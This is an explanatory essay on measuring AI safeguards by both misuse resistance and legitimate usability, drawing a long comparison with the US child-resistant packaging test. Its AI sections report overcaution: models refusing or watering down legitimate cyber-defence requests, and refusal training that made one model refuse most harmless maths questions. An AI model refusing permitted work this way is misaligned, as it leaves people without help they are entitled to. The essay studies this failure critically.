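# Measuring misuse resistance and legitimate usability together in AI safeguards

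## Two ways a safeguard can fail

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from helping with misuse. General-purpose AI systems need safeguards because the knowledge that helps a chemist or a network engineer can also help someone make a poison or break into a network. A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by turning away someone with a legitimate need. A safeguard that almost never fails in one way may fail constantly in the other, so judging one takes two measurements. Misuse resistance is how reliably the safeguard stops harmful requests, including those from people trying to get past it. Legitimate usability is how reliably people with acceptable purposes get the help they ask for.

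### What safeguards do

Some safeguards are part of the model itself. In refusal training, developers show a language model harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests it has not seen. This can require little training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed 1,000 such pairs into 20,000 ordinary examples, and two of the three small open models they trained then refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts.

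A classifier is an AI system, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that scores each request or answer and blocks those above a set threshold. The AI company Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Under those rules, its model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

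Account measures apply to the person. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of researchers, AI companies often disable accounts they find being used for crime and vet users before granting some kinds of access. Developers increasingly combine these measures, so a classifier may still catch a request that gets past the model's training.

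Misuse is harder to define. The same survey defines malicious use as using something to intentionally cause harm, which is too broad to test against. In practice, each developer defines misuse in a usage policy. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, advises developers to turn each prohibition into a requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. Ideally, the developer also states which attackers it has in mind. Legitimate use is then everything the policy permits, including professional work on dangerous subjects.

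### The same words from different people

Much of that professional work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or technique can help or harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The person asking may be testing their own company's software, or may have stolen the code and be preparing a break-in. *Navigating Dual-Use*, from the security company Irregular, points out that security professionals and criminals use the same ordinary programs to scan networks and inspect traffic. Similarly, a question about the weaknesses of a country's defences against biological attack could come from a health official or from somebody planning one.

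*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how this overlap affects defenders, using 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The tested models refused, deflected or gave watered-down answers to 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. It was 21.8% when students explained that they were authorized and 11.6% when they did not. When the researchers removed the explanation from the requests that had one, the rate for those requests fell to 13.7%.

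The models are from 2024, so these rates are out of date, though the finding about authorization is still instructive. Campbell and colleagues regard it as a failure of the models, and for the students it plainly was. But anyone, including an attacker, can claim to be on the defending team, so the claim proves very little. At most, this justifies ignoring the claim, unless attackers make it much more often than defenders do. The competition data can't show whether this is true because they include no requests from attackers.

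When the wording of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate, a developer can use other information. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets security professionals apply for access with fewer blocks, and Anthropic checks who they are and what they do before granting it. All users can ask Claude to review code for security or find flaws in their own software, but classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether a flaw is exploitable unless the user has been verified. Verification makes the decision to block depend partly on the account as well as the request. It doesn't help defenders who haven't applied or whose applications Anthropic has turned down.

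### Misses and false positives

Suppose, for the moment, that somebody has correctly labelled every request as harmful or harmless. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Safeguard blocks it | System answers it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct block | Miss |
| **Harmless request** | False positive | Correct answer |

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the safeguard lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither can be calculated from the other.

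Over-refusal means declining, blocking or weakening the answer to a request that should have been answered. It is slightly broader than the false positive rate, because a vague reply to a harmless question counts as an answer but doesn't give the user the help they wanted. The standard examples are requests that only sound dangerous. Lu and colleagues use "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. In their experiments, refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that sounded harmful rose together as safety training went on. The training that led two models to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts also led them to refuse more than 20% of the harmless lookalikes. They attribute this to the two kinds of prompt being so similar inside the model that teaching it to refuse one also pushes it towards refusing the other.

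A test made up only of harmful requests, or only of harmless ones, cannot reliably distinguish an excellent system from one that nobody would want. A system that refuses everything is useless, but it gets a perfect score on the harmful requests because its miss rate is zero. Likewise, a system that answers everything has a false positive rate of zero, so it gets a perfect score on the harmless requests despite having no safeguard.

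Researchers have built models that come close to both failures. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, started with a version of the open model Llama 3 whose safeguards had been removed. It answered between 80% and 86% of the prompts in three harmful test sets and refused none of the school mathematics questions in a harmless one. They then trained it to refuse, using a standard mix of harmful and ordinary examples. The retrained model answered at most 1.4% of the harmful prompts in any of the three sets, but it also refused 95.75% of the mathematics questions, which a test of misuse resistance alone would not have detected.

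The refusal training replaced misses with false positives and hardly improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. A safeguard that blocks a random share *p* of all requests has a false positive rate of *p* and a miss rate of 1 − *p*, so its two rates always add up to 100%. Averaged over the test sets that Xue and colleagues used, the model's two rates add up to about 90% both before and after the training.

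Commercial models show the same thing less starkly. *BioFirewall* (2026) records how often three Claude models declined when asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined more of the toxin sequences than Claude Opus 4.8 (82.8% against 76.4%), but it also declined far more of the benign ones (37.6% against 6.6%). Claude Haiku 4.5 declined almost none of either. Ranking the models only by how many toxin sequences they declined can therefore mislead. These figures should not be taken as measures of misuse resistance, though, because the task was screening, and a refusal may simply mean that the model left the job undone.

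### Moving the threshold

With a classifier, the developer chooses a point between the extremes by setting a threshold. Lowering it blocks more harmful and harmless requests. *CT0* (2026) reports results for one classifier at two thresholds, tested on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written to resemble attacks. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. Misses fell from about 222 to 90, while false positives rose from 14 to 34. A developer who published only the catch rate could have announced a large gain by lowering the threshold, without improving the classifier.

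A sensible comparison fixes one rate and measures systems on the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared classifier designs at Anthropic this way, setting thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations before testing how well each design withstood attack. Fixing a rate can change the result considerably. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a content-screening model with a DeepSeek model that had an almost identical F1 score on harmful requests, 88.5% against 88.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct. When each model's threshold was set to flag no more than 5% of safe items, the content-screening model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The paper attributes this to reasoning models' tendency to give scores very near 0 or 1, so that moving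 the threshold does little to separate real violations from safe items that look like them.

### When misuse is rare

Whether a false positive rate of 1% is low depends on the base rate, which is the share of requests that are harmful.

Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a safeguard that catches 95 of the 100. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also blocks about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Of some 10,100 blocks in total, 95 are correct, which is under 1%. Cut the false positive rate to 0.05% and the safeguard blocks about 500 harmless requests. Now 95 of roughly 595 blocks are correct, or about 16%. In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

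share of blocks that are correct = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*]

Anthropic has reported that its original classifiers blocked 95% of attacks and that their successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Because these figures come from different systems and the rate of 100 harmful requests per million is an assumption, the example illustrates the arithmetic and does not describe a product.

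Catching more harmful requests would barely raise the share of blocks that are correct. Even if the safeguard caught all 100 at the 1% rate, that share would still be about 1%, because the safeguard would also block 10,000 harmless requests. This matters most when the company acts against accounts. If every request came from a different person and the company banned each user at the first block, it would ban about 105 innocent people for every real offender at the 1% rate, and about five at 0.05%. Five misses may well be worse than 10,000 wrong blocks if they concern a biological weapon, so comparing the two requires a judgement about harm as well as a count of errors.

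Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain a far higher proportion of harmful requests than real traffic probably does. *CT0* describes one configuration that sends doubtful requests to a second model. In its test, 98.4% of flags were correct despite a false positive rate of 14.8%, because harmful requests outnumbered harmless ones by almost ten to one. With 100 harmful requests in a million, the same error rates would make only about 0.06% of flags correct. The share would be higher in real traffic, since few ordinary requests look like attacks, but the 98.4% figure is almost no help in predicting what users would experience.

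An average over all traffic can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that one harmless request in 1,000 involves malware analysis, and that a safeguard blocks half of those and nothing else. Its false positive rate is only 0.05%, but malware analysts would find the service close to unusable. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) warns that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable, and that the line between defensive and offensive cybersecurity work is often very fine. A false positive rate therefore needs a description of the harmless requests it was measured on, and ideally a separate figure for people whose work is closest to that line.

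### A law that asks for both results

Packaging regulators faced a similar problem half a century ago. Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, many medicines and household chemicals sold in the United States must come in child-resistant packaging. eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging* defines this as packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". It need not defeat every child. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets separate pass marks for children and adults, and a package has to meet both. The pass marks are written into law, and packages are tested on real people. AI safeguards mostly lack fixed numbers like these for both kinds of failure. The comparison has limits, because a cap can exploit real differences between a toddler and an adult, whereas an attacker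 and a defender may type the same sentence. Attackers, unlike toddlers, can also publish their methods for others to use.

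## The American test of child-resistant packaging

The pass marks for child-resistant packaging are in section 1700.15 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the test procedure is in section 1700.20. The CPSC last amended both in 1995. The text in force in June 2026 still matches the 2015 edition, with the same pass marks as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison prevention packaging standards* (2015) and the same procedure, including the words testers must speak, as the CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging*.

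A package passes if at least 85% of young children fail to open it in five minutes, at least 80% have still not opened it after a demonstration and five more minutes, and at least 90% of older adults can open it and close it again. A child who opens the package corresponds to a miss, and an adult who cannot use it corresponds to a false positive. A package can therefore pass with a miss rate of up to 20% and a false positive rate of up to 10%. These rates add up to 30%, while blocking people at random gives rates that add up to 100%, so a package that is as hard for children to use as for adults cannot pass.

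### The child test

Testers start with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. Thirty percent are 42 to 44 months old, 40% are 45 to 48 months and 30% are 49 to 51 months, with nearly equal numbers of boys and girls. No more than 20% of the children may come from one site, and no tester may test more than 30% of them, so one unusual nursery school or one careless tester can't decide the result.

Before the test, an adult opens and recloses each package at least once, out of the children's sight. Some commenters wanted testers to tighten screw caps to a fixed torque instead, so that the result would not depend on the strength of whoever closed them. CPSC refused in *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), the rule that created the present test, because a cap closed by a person is more like what a child finds at home.

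The children work in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their own nursery school. The tester hands each child an identical package and says, "Please try to open this for me." They have five minutes. They may bang the package on the floor, pry at it, talk about it and watch each other, but neither may try the other's package. The tester gently encourages a child who gets bored, but may not offer a reward or call the test a game. A child who refuses to take part normally counts as not having opened the package.

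If either package is still closed after five minutes, the tester opens another one about two feet in front of the children, at normal speed and without explaining anything. The tester then tells the children they can use their teeth, unless both already have. They get five more minutes.

The demonstration helps testers distinguish children who work out how to open a package from those who copy somebody who knows how. Copying matters because a child at home has probably watched a parent open the same bottle many times. If 15% of children have opened the package before the demonstration, only another 5% may do so afterwards for the package to pass. The equivalent for an AI safeguard would be to count how many people get past it before and after they see a working bypass.

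The remark about teeth also makes the test more like home, where children often bite packages. The CPSC found that they are less likely to do this in front of an adult stranger. Some commenters wanted testers to mention teeth before the demonstration, because children who heard the remark afterwards put the package straight into their mouths and ignored what they had just seen. The agency replied that, with the order changed, the demonstration might make children forget about their teeth. It didn't want to make the test harder or easier without evidence that this was needed.

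A child who opens the package or gets at its contents counts as a failure. With blister packs and other unit packaging, which hold each dose separately, a child counts as a failure only by reaching enough doses to cause serious injury or illness in a 25-pound child, or more than eight doses, whichever number is lower. This is the only part of the test that takes account of how much harm a failure would do. Unit packaging also has to meet only the 80% mark. Packaging companies argued that blister packs are child-resistant by nature, since a child has to open the doses one at a time. The CPSC answered that 80% to 90% of children could reach at least one dose in ordinary blister packs, and that a single tablet of some medicines had put children into comas.

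### Stopping after 50 children

Before 1995, each test needed 200 children. Testers now add groups of 50 until the result is clear, with 200 as the maximum. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the number of openings at which they stop or go on:

| Children tested so far | First 5 minutes: pass | Continue | Fail | Full 10 minutes: pass | Continue | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 | 4–10 | 11 or more | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15 or more |
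| 100 | 4–10 | 11–18 | 19 or more | 6–15 | 16–24 | 25 or more |
| 150 | 11–18 | 19–25 | 26 or more | 16–25 | 26–34 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 19–30 | – | 31 or more | 26–40 | – | 41 or more |

The counts are cumulative, and a package has to pass at both time limits. Suppose 5 of the first 50 children open a package within five minutes and 9 within ten. Both numbers fall in the "continue" range, so the testers bring in another 50 children. If 3 of the second group open it within five minutes and 5 within ten, the totals are 8 and 14 out of 100, and the package passes.

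Passing early takes a much better result than passing at the end. A package passes after 50 children if no more than three (6%) open it, and after 200 if no more than 30 (15%) do, which is the most that the 85% requirement allows. It fails after 50 only if at least 11 (22%) open it, a much higher rate than is needed to fail at the end. Chance can easily shift the count in a group of 50 by a few openings, so testers stop there only when the count is well away from the limit.

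The binomial distribution shows how well this works. It gives the chance of each possible number of openings if every child has the same chance of opening the package and no child affects another. For a package that exactly 15% of children can open in five minutes, the chance of three or fewer openings among the first 50 is

P(X ≤ 3) = Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(50 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 3, ≈ 0.046

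or 4.6%. For a package that exactly 20% can open in ten minutes, the chance of five or fewer openings is 4.8%. Borderline packages therefore seldom pass on the first group. A package that only 2% of children can open in five minutes meets the first mark 98% of the time, so a good design will usually need only 50 children.

Most borderline packages go on to further groups. Counting only the five-minute results, a package exactly at the 15% limit ends up passing about 52% of the time, close to the even odds that a package on the limit must have. Testing in groups of 50 saves effort on packages that are clearly good or clearly bad.

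These figures somewhat understate the uncertainty because the children are tested in pairs, and one child may see how the other opens the package. If results within pairs have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the count is (1 + *r*) times the binomial variance. With a correlation of 0.3, for illustration, 200 children would provide about as much information as 154 tested separately.

### The adult test

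The adult panel has 100 people: 25 aged 50 to 54, 25 aged 55 to 59 and 50 aged 60 to 70. Seventy percent are women. In 1995 this panel replaced a panel of people aged 18 to 45, because many adults struggled with packages that the younger panel had passed. The younger panel is still used only for aerosols and for products that need a metal container with a metal cap, and it has a single five-minute period.

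Each older adult works alone, with only the instructions a customer would get. The person first has up to five minutes to read them and to open and close the package. The tester then hands over an identical package, and the person has one minute to open it and close it properly. The tester doesn't mention the time limits because the CPSC thought this might make people anxious. To count as a success, the person must open the first package within five minutes and both open and close the second within one.

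The five-minute period gives people time to work out an unfamiliar package, and the one-minute period tests whether they can then open it quickly. Five minutes is probably far longer than most people would spend on a medicine bottle, so a test with only that limit would pass packages that customers give up on. The CPSC first proposed a one-minute test after 30 seconds of practice, but commenters objected that this would eliminate unfamiliar designs, and one suggested a five-minute practice period. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1994), an earlier proposal for the new rule, reports a trial of the test with five minutes of practice on eight kinds of package. People opened all eight significantly faster the second time, and one minute was ample.

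Anyone who can't open the first package within five minutes then tries two ordinary ones, a snap cap and a screw cap, with a minute for each. Testers replace anyone on the panel who can't open and close both of these. The CPSC had planned to screen everyone at the start, but testing firms reported that trying so many packages frustrated and confused people.

Screening only the people who fail to open the package can raise its score but never lower it. Suppose 90 of 104 people succeed and 14 can't open the package. If 4 of those 14 also fail the screening, testers exclude them, and the package passes with 90 out of 100. If everyone counted, it would score 86.5%.

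Commenters asked for exclusions that would have raised scores much further. One wanted to exclude older people who couldn't open the child-resistant package being tested, but the CPSC pointed out that every package would then score 100%. Another wanted to exclude anyone who stopped trying within two minutes. The agency refused because people who give up in a test are likely to give up at home too, and are probably the most likely to misuse the packaging.

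### Packages near the pass mark

A single panel of 100 determines whether a package passes the adult test, which has no equivalent of the "continue" column. The binomial distribution again gives the chance of passing.

| Share of eligible adults who can use the package | Chance of passing with 100 people |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 88% | 33% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 92% | 82% |
| 95% | 99% |

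A package that just meets the requirement fails about four times in ten, and one that falls slightly short passes a third of the time. Manufacturers complained about this. According to the CPSC, commenters said that a package would have to score 95% in one test to ensure that it passed consistently at 90%. This is consistent with the table, where passing becomes nearly certain only when about 95% of adults can use the package. Some commenters suggested dropping people aged 71 to 75 from the proposed panel or lowering the pass mark to 85%. But with a lower mark, packages close to 85% would pass or fail by luck instead.

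CPSC staff proposed testing adults sequentially as well, in panels of 100 up to a maximum of 400. A package would pass if it scored at least 95.1% after 100 adults, 94.0% after 200, 93.4% after 300 or 90% after 400. It would fail early if it scored 80.7% or lower after 100, 83.8% or lower after 200, or 85.1% or lower after 300. The staff chose the thresholds for stopping early so that a 98% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true score, would lie entirely above or below 90%.

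A larger sample would have made the test more accurate. With 400 people, a package that 92% of adults can use passes about 94% of the time instead of 82%, and one that 88% can use passes about 12% of the time instead of 33%. But even good packages would often have needed a second panel, because one that 95% of adults can use has about a 44% chance of reaching 95.1% with the first 100 people. When the CPSC tried the scheme on eight packages already on sale, four clearly passed with 100 people, and the other four might have needed 200.

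Commenters now objected to the cost, and several claimed that the 95.1% mark had made the test stricter. The CPSC denied this, since the underlying requirement was still 90%, but it dropped the sequential test for adults. It was mainly concerned about the hardest packages, which it expected a single panel to catch. The two hardest in its earlier tests had scored 79.8% and 76.8% with people aged 51 to 70, and the table shows that packages like these have almost no chance of passing. So the test is good at removing the hardest packages, but a single pass is weak evidence that 90% of adults can use a package.

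Differences between testing firms add to the uncertainty. The Institute for Standards Research, part of the standards body ASTM, had four firms each run four adult panels on two packages. No panel scored below 90%, but the firms' scores for one package differed by more than chance would explain, because one firm recorded an unusually high success rate. The CPSC never learned why, but suspected that this firm had run the test differently.

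### Children check the adults' work

Using a package properly includes closing it so that children can't open it. A tester can see or measure whether some caps have locked, but others, such as screw caps that depend on how hard someone turns them, can look closed without being secure. For these, the CPSC uses an adult-resecuring test, in which children try to open the packages that the adults closed.

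The adults go through their usual test. Testers then take every package that looks properly closed and, without touching the cap, give it to a child, who follows the ordinary ten-minute procedure. Even a correctly closed package may let in 20% of children, so only openings above that share count against the adults. If *f* adults fail outright and children open *c* of the remaining 100 − *f* packages, then

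adult score = 100 − *f* − max(0, *c* − 0.2 × (100 − *f*))

Suppose that 4 of 100 adults fail and children open 25 of the other 96 packages. Twenty percent of 96 is 19.2, so the excess is 5.8. Adding the 4 adult failures gives 9.8, so the adult score is 90.2%, just above the 90% needed to pass. If the children had opened one more package, the score would have been 89.2%. In an example from the CPSC, 93 of 100 adults seemed to succeed, but children opened 22 of the 93 packages and the score dropped to 89.6%.

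A separate child test measures how well a correctly closed package resists children, and a separate adult test may measure only whether adults think they have closed it. The resecuring test measures how well the package resists children after an adult has used it. It therefore catches a design that does well on both separate tests but depends on a final twist that many adults leave out.

The 20% allowance is crude. In the CPSC's tests of newer packages, some kept out 97% of children, while the agency estimated that misused packages kept out less than 9%. At those rates, about 18 of 96 adults could leave a package insecure without lowering the adult score, because children would still open no more than 20% of the packages. The allowance can also penalize adults who made no mistakes. If a package lets in exactly 20% of children even when closed correctly, children will by chance open more than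 20% of the packages in about half of all tests. Averaged over all tests, the adult score would drop by about 1.6 points even if every adult had closed the package correctly.

### Whether ease of use weakens the package

Several commenters feared that making packages easier for older adults to open would also make them easier for children. One submitted graphs of five packages that seemed to show this. The CPSC couldn't check the graphs because the commenter hadn't supplied raw data or identified the packages. It also noted that two of the five packages still scored at least 96% on both tests.

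The CPSC's own results were better than the critics expected. Adults aged 60 to 75 succeeded with the newer reclosable packages 95% to 99% of the time, and the packages kept out 97% to 100% of children. These results came from a handful of designs already on sale, so they show that a package can do very well on both tests, but not that every product can have one. The agency acknowledged this when it offered some manufacturers more time if they could not yet meet the adult requirement without making their packages significantly less child-resistant.

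Loosening an existing cap makes it easier for both children and adults to open, just as raising a classifier's threshold lets through more harmful and legitimate requests. A better mechanism can improve both child resistance and ease of use for adults. Manufacturers are free to look for one because the law sets the results that packaging must achieve and forbids the CPSC to prescribe particular designs.

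### Who is on the panels

The children in the test are older than most of those who swallow poisons at home. *Chasing red herrings*, a study of whether visual distractions on a package slow children down, reports that two-year-olds account for more calls to American poison centres than any other age group. Packaging companies used this to argue that the test was too strict and should use two-year-olds, or else give the children less time or allow more of them to open the package.

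The CPSC refused to base the test on two-year-olds because the law protects all children under five, and the older ones would be left unprotected. It added that the panel already leaves out children of 52 to 59 months, the most capable in the protected group. The choice makes sense if older children are generally stronger and better at solving problems, since a package that stops most four-year-olds should then stop even more two-year-olds. But this makes the child score closer to a stress test against fairly capable children, and it doesn't estimate how often a typical child at risk would open the package.

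The adult panel over-represents people who are likely to find packages hard to open. The CPSC kept the panel 70% female, partly because women did most of the childcare, but mainly because women have less strength on average and it wanted to test people nearer the lower limit of strength. It originally proposed a panel aged 60 to 75. Industry groups objected that older people were not the "normal adults" mentioned in the law. The agency cited a Senate report that defined the phrase as the broad range of adults without handicaps that hinder their use of the packaging. It still changed the range to 50 to 70 to reduce the burden on manufacturers, after finding that the packages that scored above 90% with people aged 61 to 75 were the same ones that did so with people aged 51 to 70.

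The selection rules, however, require testers to leave out anyone with an "obvious or overt physical or mental disability", as well as anyone who can't read the consent form, even if they have just forgotten their glasses. Bix, de la Fuente and colleagues (2009), in *Is the test of senior friendly/child resistant packaging ethical?*, argue that this is unjust. Manufacturers have less reason to design for people who are excluded from the test, and those people may have to buy medicine in ordinary packaging, which doesn't protect any children they live with. The 2000 census counted 2.4 million Americans who were caring for grandchildren in their own homes.

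They also object on technical grounds that the rules don't define an obvious disability, so testers have to judge by eye. One may exclude a man in a wheelchair, while another may decide that the wheelchair has nothing to do with opening a bottle. Bix and colleagues propose dropping this judgement and defining a "normal adult" as anyone who can open and close both of the two ordinary packages. This would make the panel more representative and the test more consistent, and it is hard to see a good argument for keeping the visual check. However, the new definition would still exclude people whose hands are too weak for an ordinary screw cap.

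The Medicine Maker's *Designing packaging for the elderly* calls the test's age range of 50 to 70 unsatisfactory because it doesn't reflect the population. In the CPSC's tests, people aged 71 to 75 did significantly worse than those aged 60 to 70. A score of 90% therefore applies only to a selected group, and the figure for everyone who takes medicine is probably lower.

The CPSC also worried that repeated testing could distort a panel, because people who had failed once would decline to take part again, leaving volunteers who were good at opening packages. It limited each person to two packages per sitting and recommended against visiting the same group, such as a seniors' club, more than three or four times a year. It didn't set a minimum gap between tests for each person, because it had no practical way to check.

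### Who runs the test

The CPSC doesn't approve packages before they go on sale. According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, anyone who follows the procedure may run the test, and the company that fills the package must certify that the package complies. The agency recommends a new test when the company changes the material, the manufacturing process, the contents or the combination of cap and bottle, and when it receives complaints.

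Leaving the test to companies makes borderline results a bigger problem. If a manufacturer ran the adult test twice on a package that 88% of adults can use and relied on the better score, the package's chance of passing would rise from 33% to about 56%.

Other countries have copied much of the American test. The main international version, ISO 8317, covers reclosable packages. The current edition, ISO's *Child-resistant packaging* (2015), also has separate requirements for children and adults. BSI, the British standards body, describes almost the same test: children of 42 to 51 months, two five-minute periods with a silent demonstration between them, adults aged 50 to 70, and pass marks of 85%, 80% and 90%. Testing is also sequential, but it usually takes only 30 to 60 children. A related standard lets manufacturers who make minor changes to a package that has already passed use machines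 to compare the new version with the old one, for example by measuring the force needed to open each.

Despite the similarities between the tests, the CPSC does not accept ISO 8317 results as proof of compliance, citing key differences in the methods. It made an exception from June 2020 to June 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it also let companies use resecuring-test results to support a child-test result. ISO intends its standard only for approving a type of package, not for checking the quality of the packages a factory later produces.

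## How child-resistance is lost in use

In the official test, children get packages that somebody has just closed with care. At home, the closure may have worn out, or an adult may have left it open or avoided it by moving the contents, changing the cap or buying ordinary packaging. Wear is an engineering problem, but people often leave packages open or avoid them because they are hard to use. A package that adults find difficult can therefore protect children less well than its child-test score suggests.

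### Wear

The Code of Federal Regulations requires child-resistant packaging to keep meeting its pass marks "for the number of openings and closings customary for its size and contents". The packaging must also keep working in contact with the product, which might, for example, soften a plastic cap. Companies can show both without testing used packages on children. For wear, they may rely on a technical evaluation of physical wear and stress, the force needed to work the closure and similar factors, if it shows that normal use should not make the package less effective. The rule gives no number of openings for any product, so each company must decide what is customary.

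Companies that do test used packages can follow a procedure that the CPSC added to the child test in 1995, after commenters asked for instructions on wear. Four testers each take a quarter of the packages and open and reclose every one, repeating the round in the same order until they have opened each package ten times, or another chosen number of times. Nobody opens the packages again before the children get them. The testers record who handled each package, which should help show whether one person's grip affected the results.

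Someone who takes one tablet a day from a bottle of 50 reaches ten openings after only ten days, with 40 tablets left. The procedure is also optional, since the instructions call for only one opening unless more are appropriate. It applies only to the child test, although wear could also make a closure stiffer and so harder for adults to open.

The CPSC had another reason for refusing to let testers tighten caps to a fixed torque, or turning force. A test at one torque shows how well a cap resists children when someone closes it at least that tightly, but not when they close it more loosely. The torque applied at the factory matters only until someone first opens the cap. The commenters who wanted a fixed torque also hadn't explained how to choose one.

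Wear changes the package, so a child who has never seen it may open it on the first try. Repeated attempts leave the package the same but give the child more chances, and perhaps let the child learn from earlier failures. To measure wear, testers would use a package many times and then give it to new children, while for repeated attempts they would give the same children a fresh package each day. The distinction matters for AI safeguards because answering requests doesn't wear out a fixed model, so an attacker who succeeds on the hundredth attempt faced the same safeguard on the first 99.

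Few published studies measure child-resistance after repeated opening. Goodfellow's *Have you ever wondered exactly how hard should a pill bottle be* (2025) describes tests that a materials company ran for a drug manufacturer. Its engineers pressed down on the caps with a force of 80 newtons, to imitate a person overcoming the child lock, and measured the torque needed to open them on first use, on second use, and after 60 and 120 openings. The company published no figures, and torque alone wouldn't show how many more children could open a worn bottle. BSI's *Protecting the consumer with child resistant packaging standards* describes machine tests for slightly modified packages, which have the same limitation. The public evidence is therefore too limited to show whether wear is a minor problem or a serious one.

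A ban on reuse at least limits how worn a package can get. In the current eCFR text, the ban covers oral prescription drugs, aspirin, ibuprofen and several other medicines, but not household chemicals such as turpentine or drain cleaner.

### Why adults defeat the cap

There is much more evidence about what adults do. The CPSC used it to justify its switch to an older adult panel in 1995. Some of it came from a telephone survey of about 3,000 people, reported in 1980, on how they used medicines and household chemicals.

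| What people did | Number of people | Share whose main reason was difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Left the child-resistant cap off | 313 | 42% |
| Moved the contents to another container | 389 | 43% |
| Replaced the cap with an ordinary one | 232 | 59% |

Difficulty clearly mattered, but most people who left caps off or moved the contents had some other main reason, so an easier cap might not have changed what they did. The survey also counted only what people would admit over the telephone.

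Younger adults also had difficulty. Depending on the type of package, between 22% and 64% of 800 adults aged 18 to 45 said typical child-resistant packages were difficult to use, even though the packages had passed the old adult test. That test measured whether people could open a package in five minutes, and people can do that and still find the package difficult. Older adults did worse, and up to 44% of those aged 61 to 75 couldn't open packages that had passed.

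The CPSC replaced the younger panel with adults aged 50 to 70, reasoning that if 90% of them could use a package, few younger people were likely to find it hard. It could instead have kept the younger panel and asked its members whether each package was difficult, but its staff thought this would make the test less objective and the results more variable.

### What happened before children were poisoned

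Two studies looked at actual poisonings. A 1989 CPSC study used a statistical sample of children under five treated in hospital emergency rooms after swallowing medicine. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the categories the agency reported.

| State of the medicine | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Bought in ordinary packaging | 40% |
| Removed from a child-resistant package beforehand | 9% |
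| In a child-resistant package left open | 6% |
| In a container with a different top | 2% |
| None of these | 43% |

Avoiding child-resistant packages was much more common than leaving them open. The 43% probably includes children who opened a properly closed package. It may also include cases where the closure was worn or an adult had put the cap back without locking it, since both can look secure.

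The other study, from 1986, covered about 2,000 cases at nine poison control centres. Among the cases involving toxic drugs, about 6% involved a child-resistant closure that was loose or off, 17% medicine that someone had moved to another container, and 18% ordinary packaging. The two studies have similar figures for open child-resistant packages but different ones for ordinary packaging, perhaps because they counted different kinds of case.

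These results suggest that easier packages would help mainly because fewer people would avoid them, and less because people would close the packages they already had. The 1989 study also found that 16% of the prescription medicines that children swallowed belonged to a grandparent, which is a reason to test older adults in particular.

### Convenience or safety

Packaging companies objected that the new test was about convenience, and argued that the CPSC should not require easier caps if they didn't make children safer. The objection came very late, after CPSC (1995) had announced the rule in January. That announcement included a statement from the agency's chairman, Ann Brown, that hard-to-open caps defeat their purpose if adults leave them off. An industry group, the Coalition for Responsible Packaging, circulated its arguments in February, and the agency delayed publishing the rule to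 hear them.

The CPSC replied partly with a legal argument. The 1970 Act's definition of child-resistant packaging includes ease of use for adults, so the agency has to enforce that requirement. This answers the claim that the agency lacked the power to act, but not the claim that the change would do no good.

The agency relied on research showing that people are more likely to bypass a safety measure when it takes more effort. Its tests had also shown that easier packages could still keep out nearly all children. One commenter objected that each percentage point of lost child-resistance could mean 32 million product failures a year, which is 1% of the 3.2 billion child-resistant packages then made annually. That figure overstates the danger, because a package can fail only if a child tries to open it.

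The calculation also leaves out packages that adults misuse. Suppose that a correctly closed package keeps out a share *R* of children, a misused one keeps out a share *R*₀, and adults misuse a share *u* of packages. Then

share of children kept out = (1 − *u*)*R* + *uR*₀

The CPSC put *R*₀ at less than 9%. This example uses 9% to compare a stiff cap that keeps out 97% of children in the child test with an easier one that keeps out 95%. If adults misuse 20% of the stiff caps and 5% of the easier ones, the stiff cap keeps out 79.4% of children overall and the easier cap 90.7%. The misuse rates are invented, but they show how a package with a worse child-test score can protect more children.

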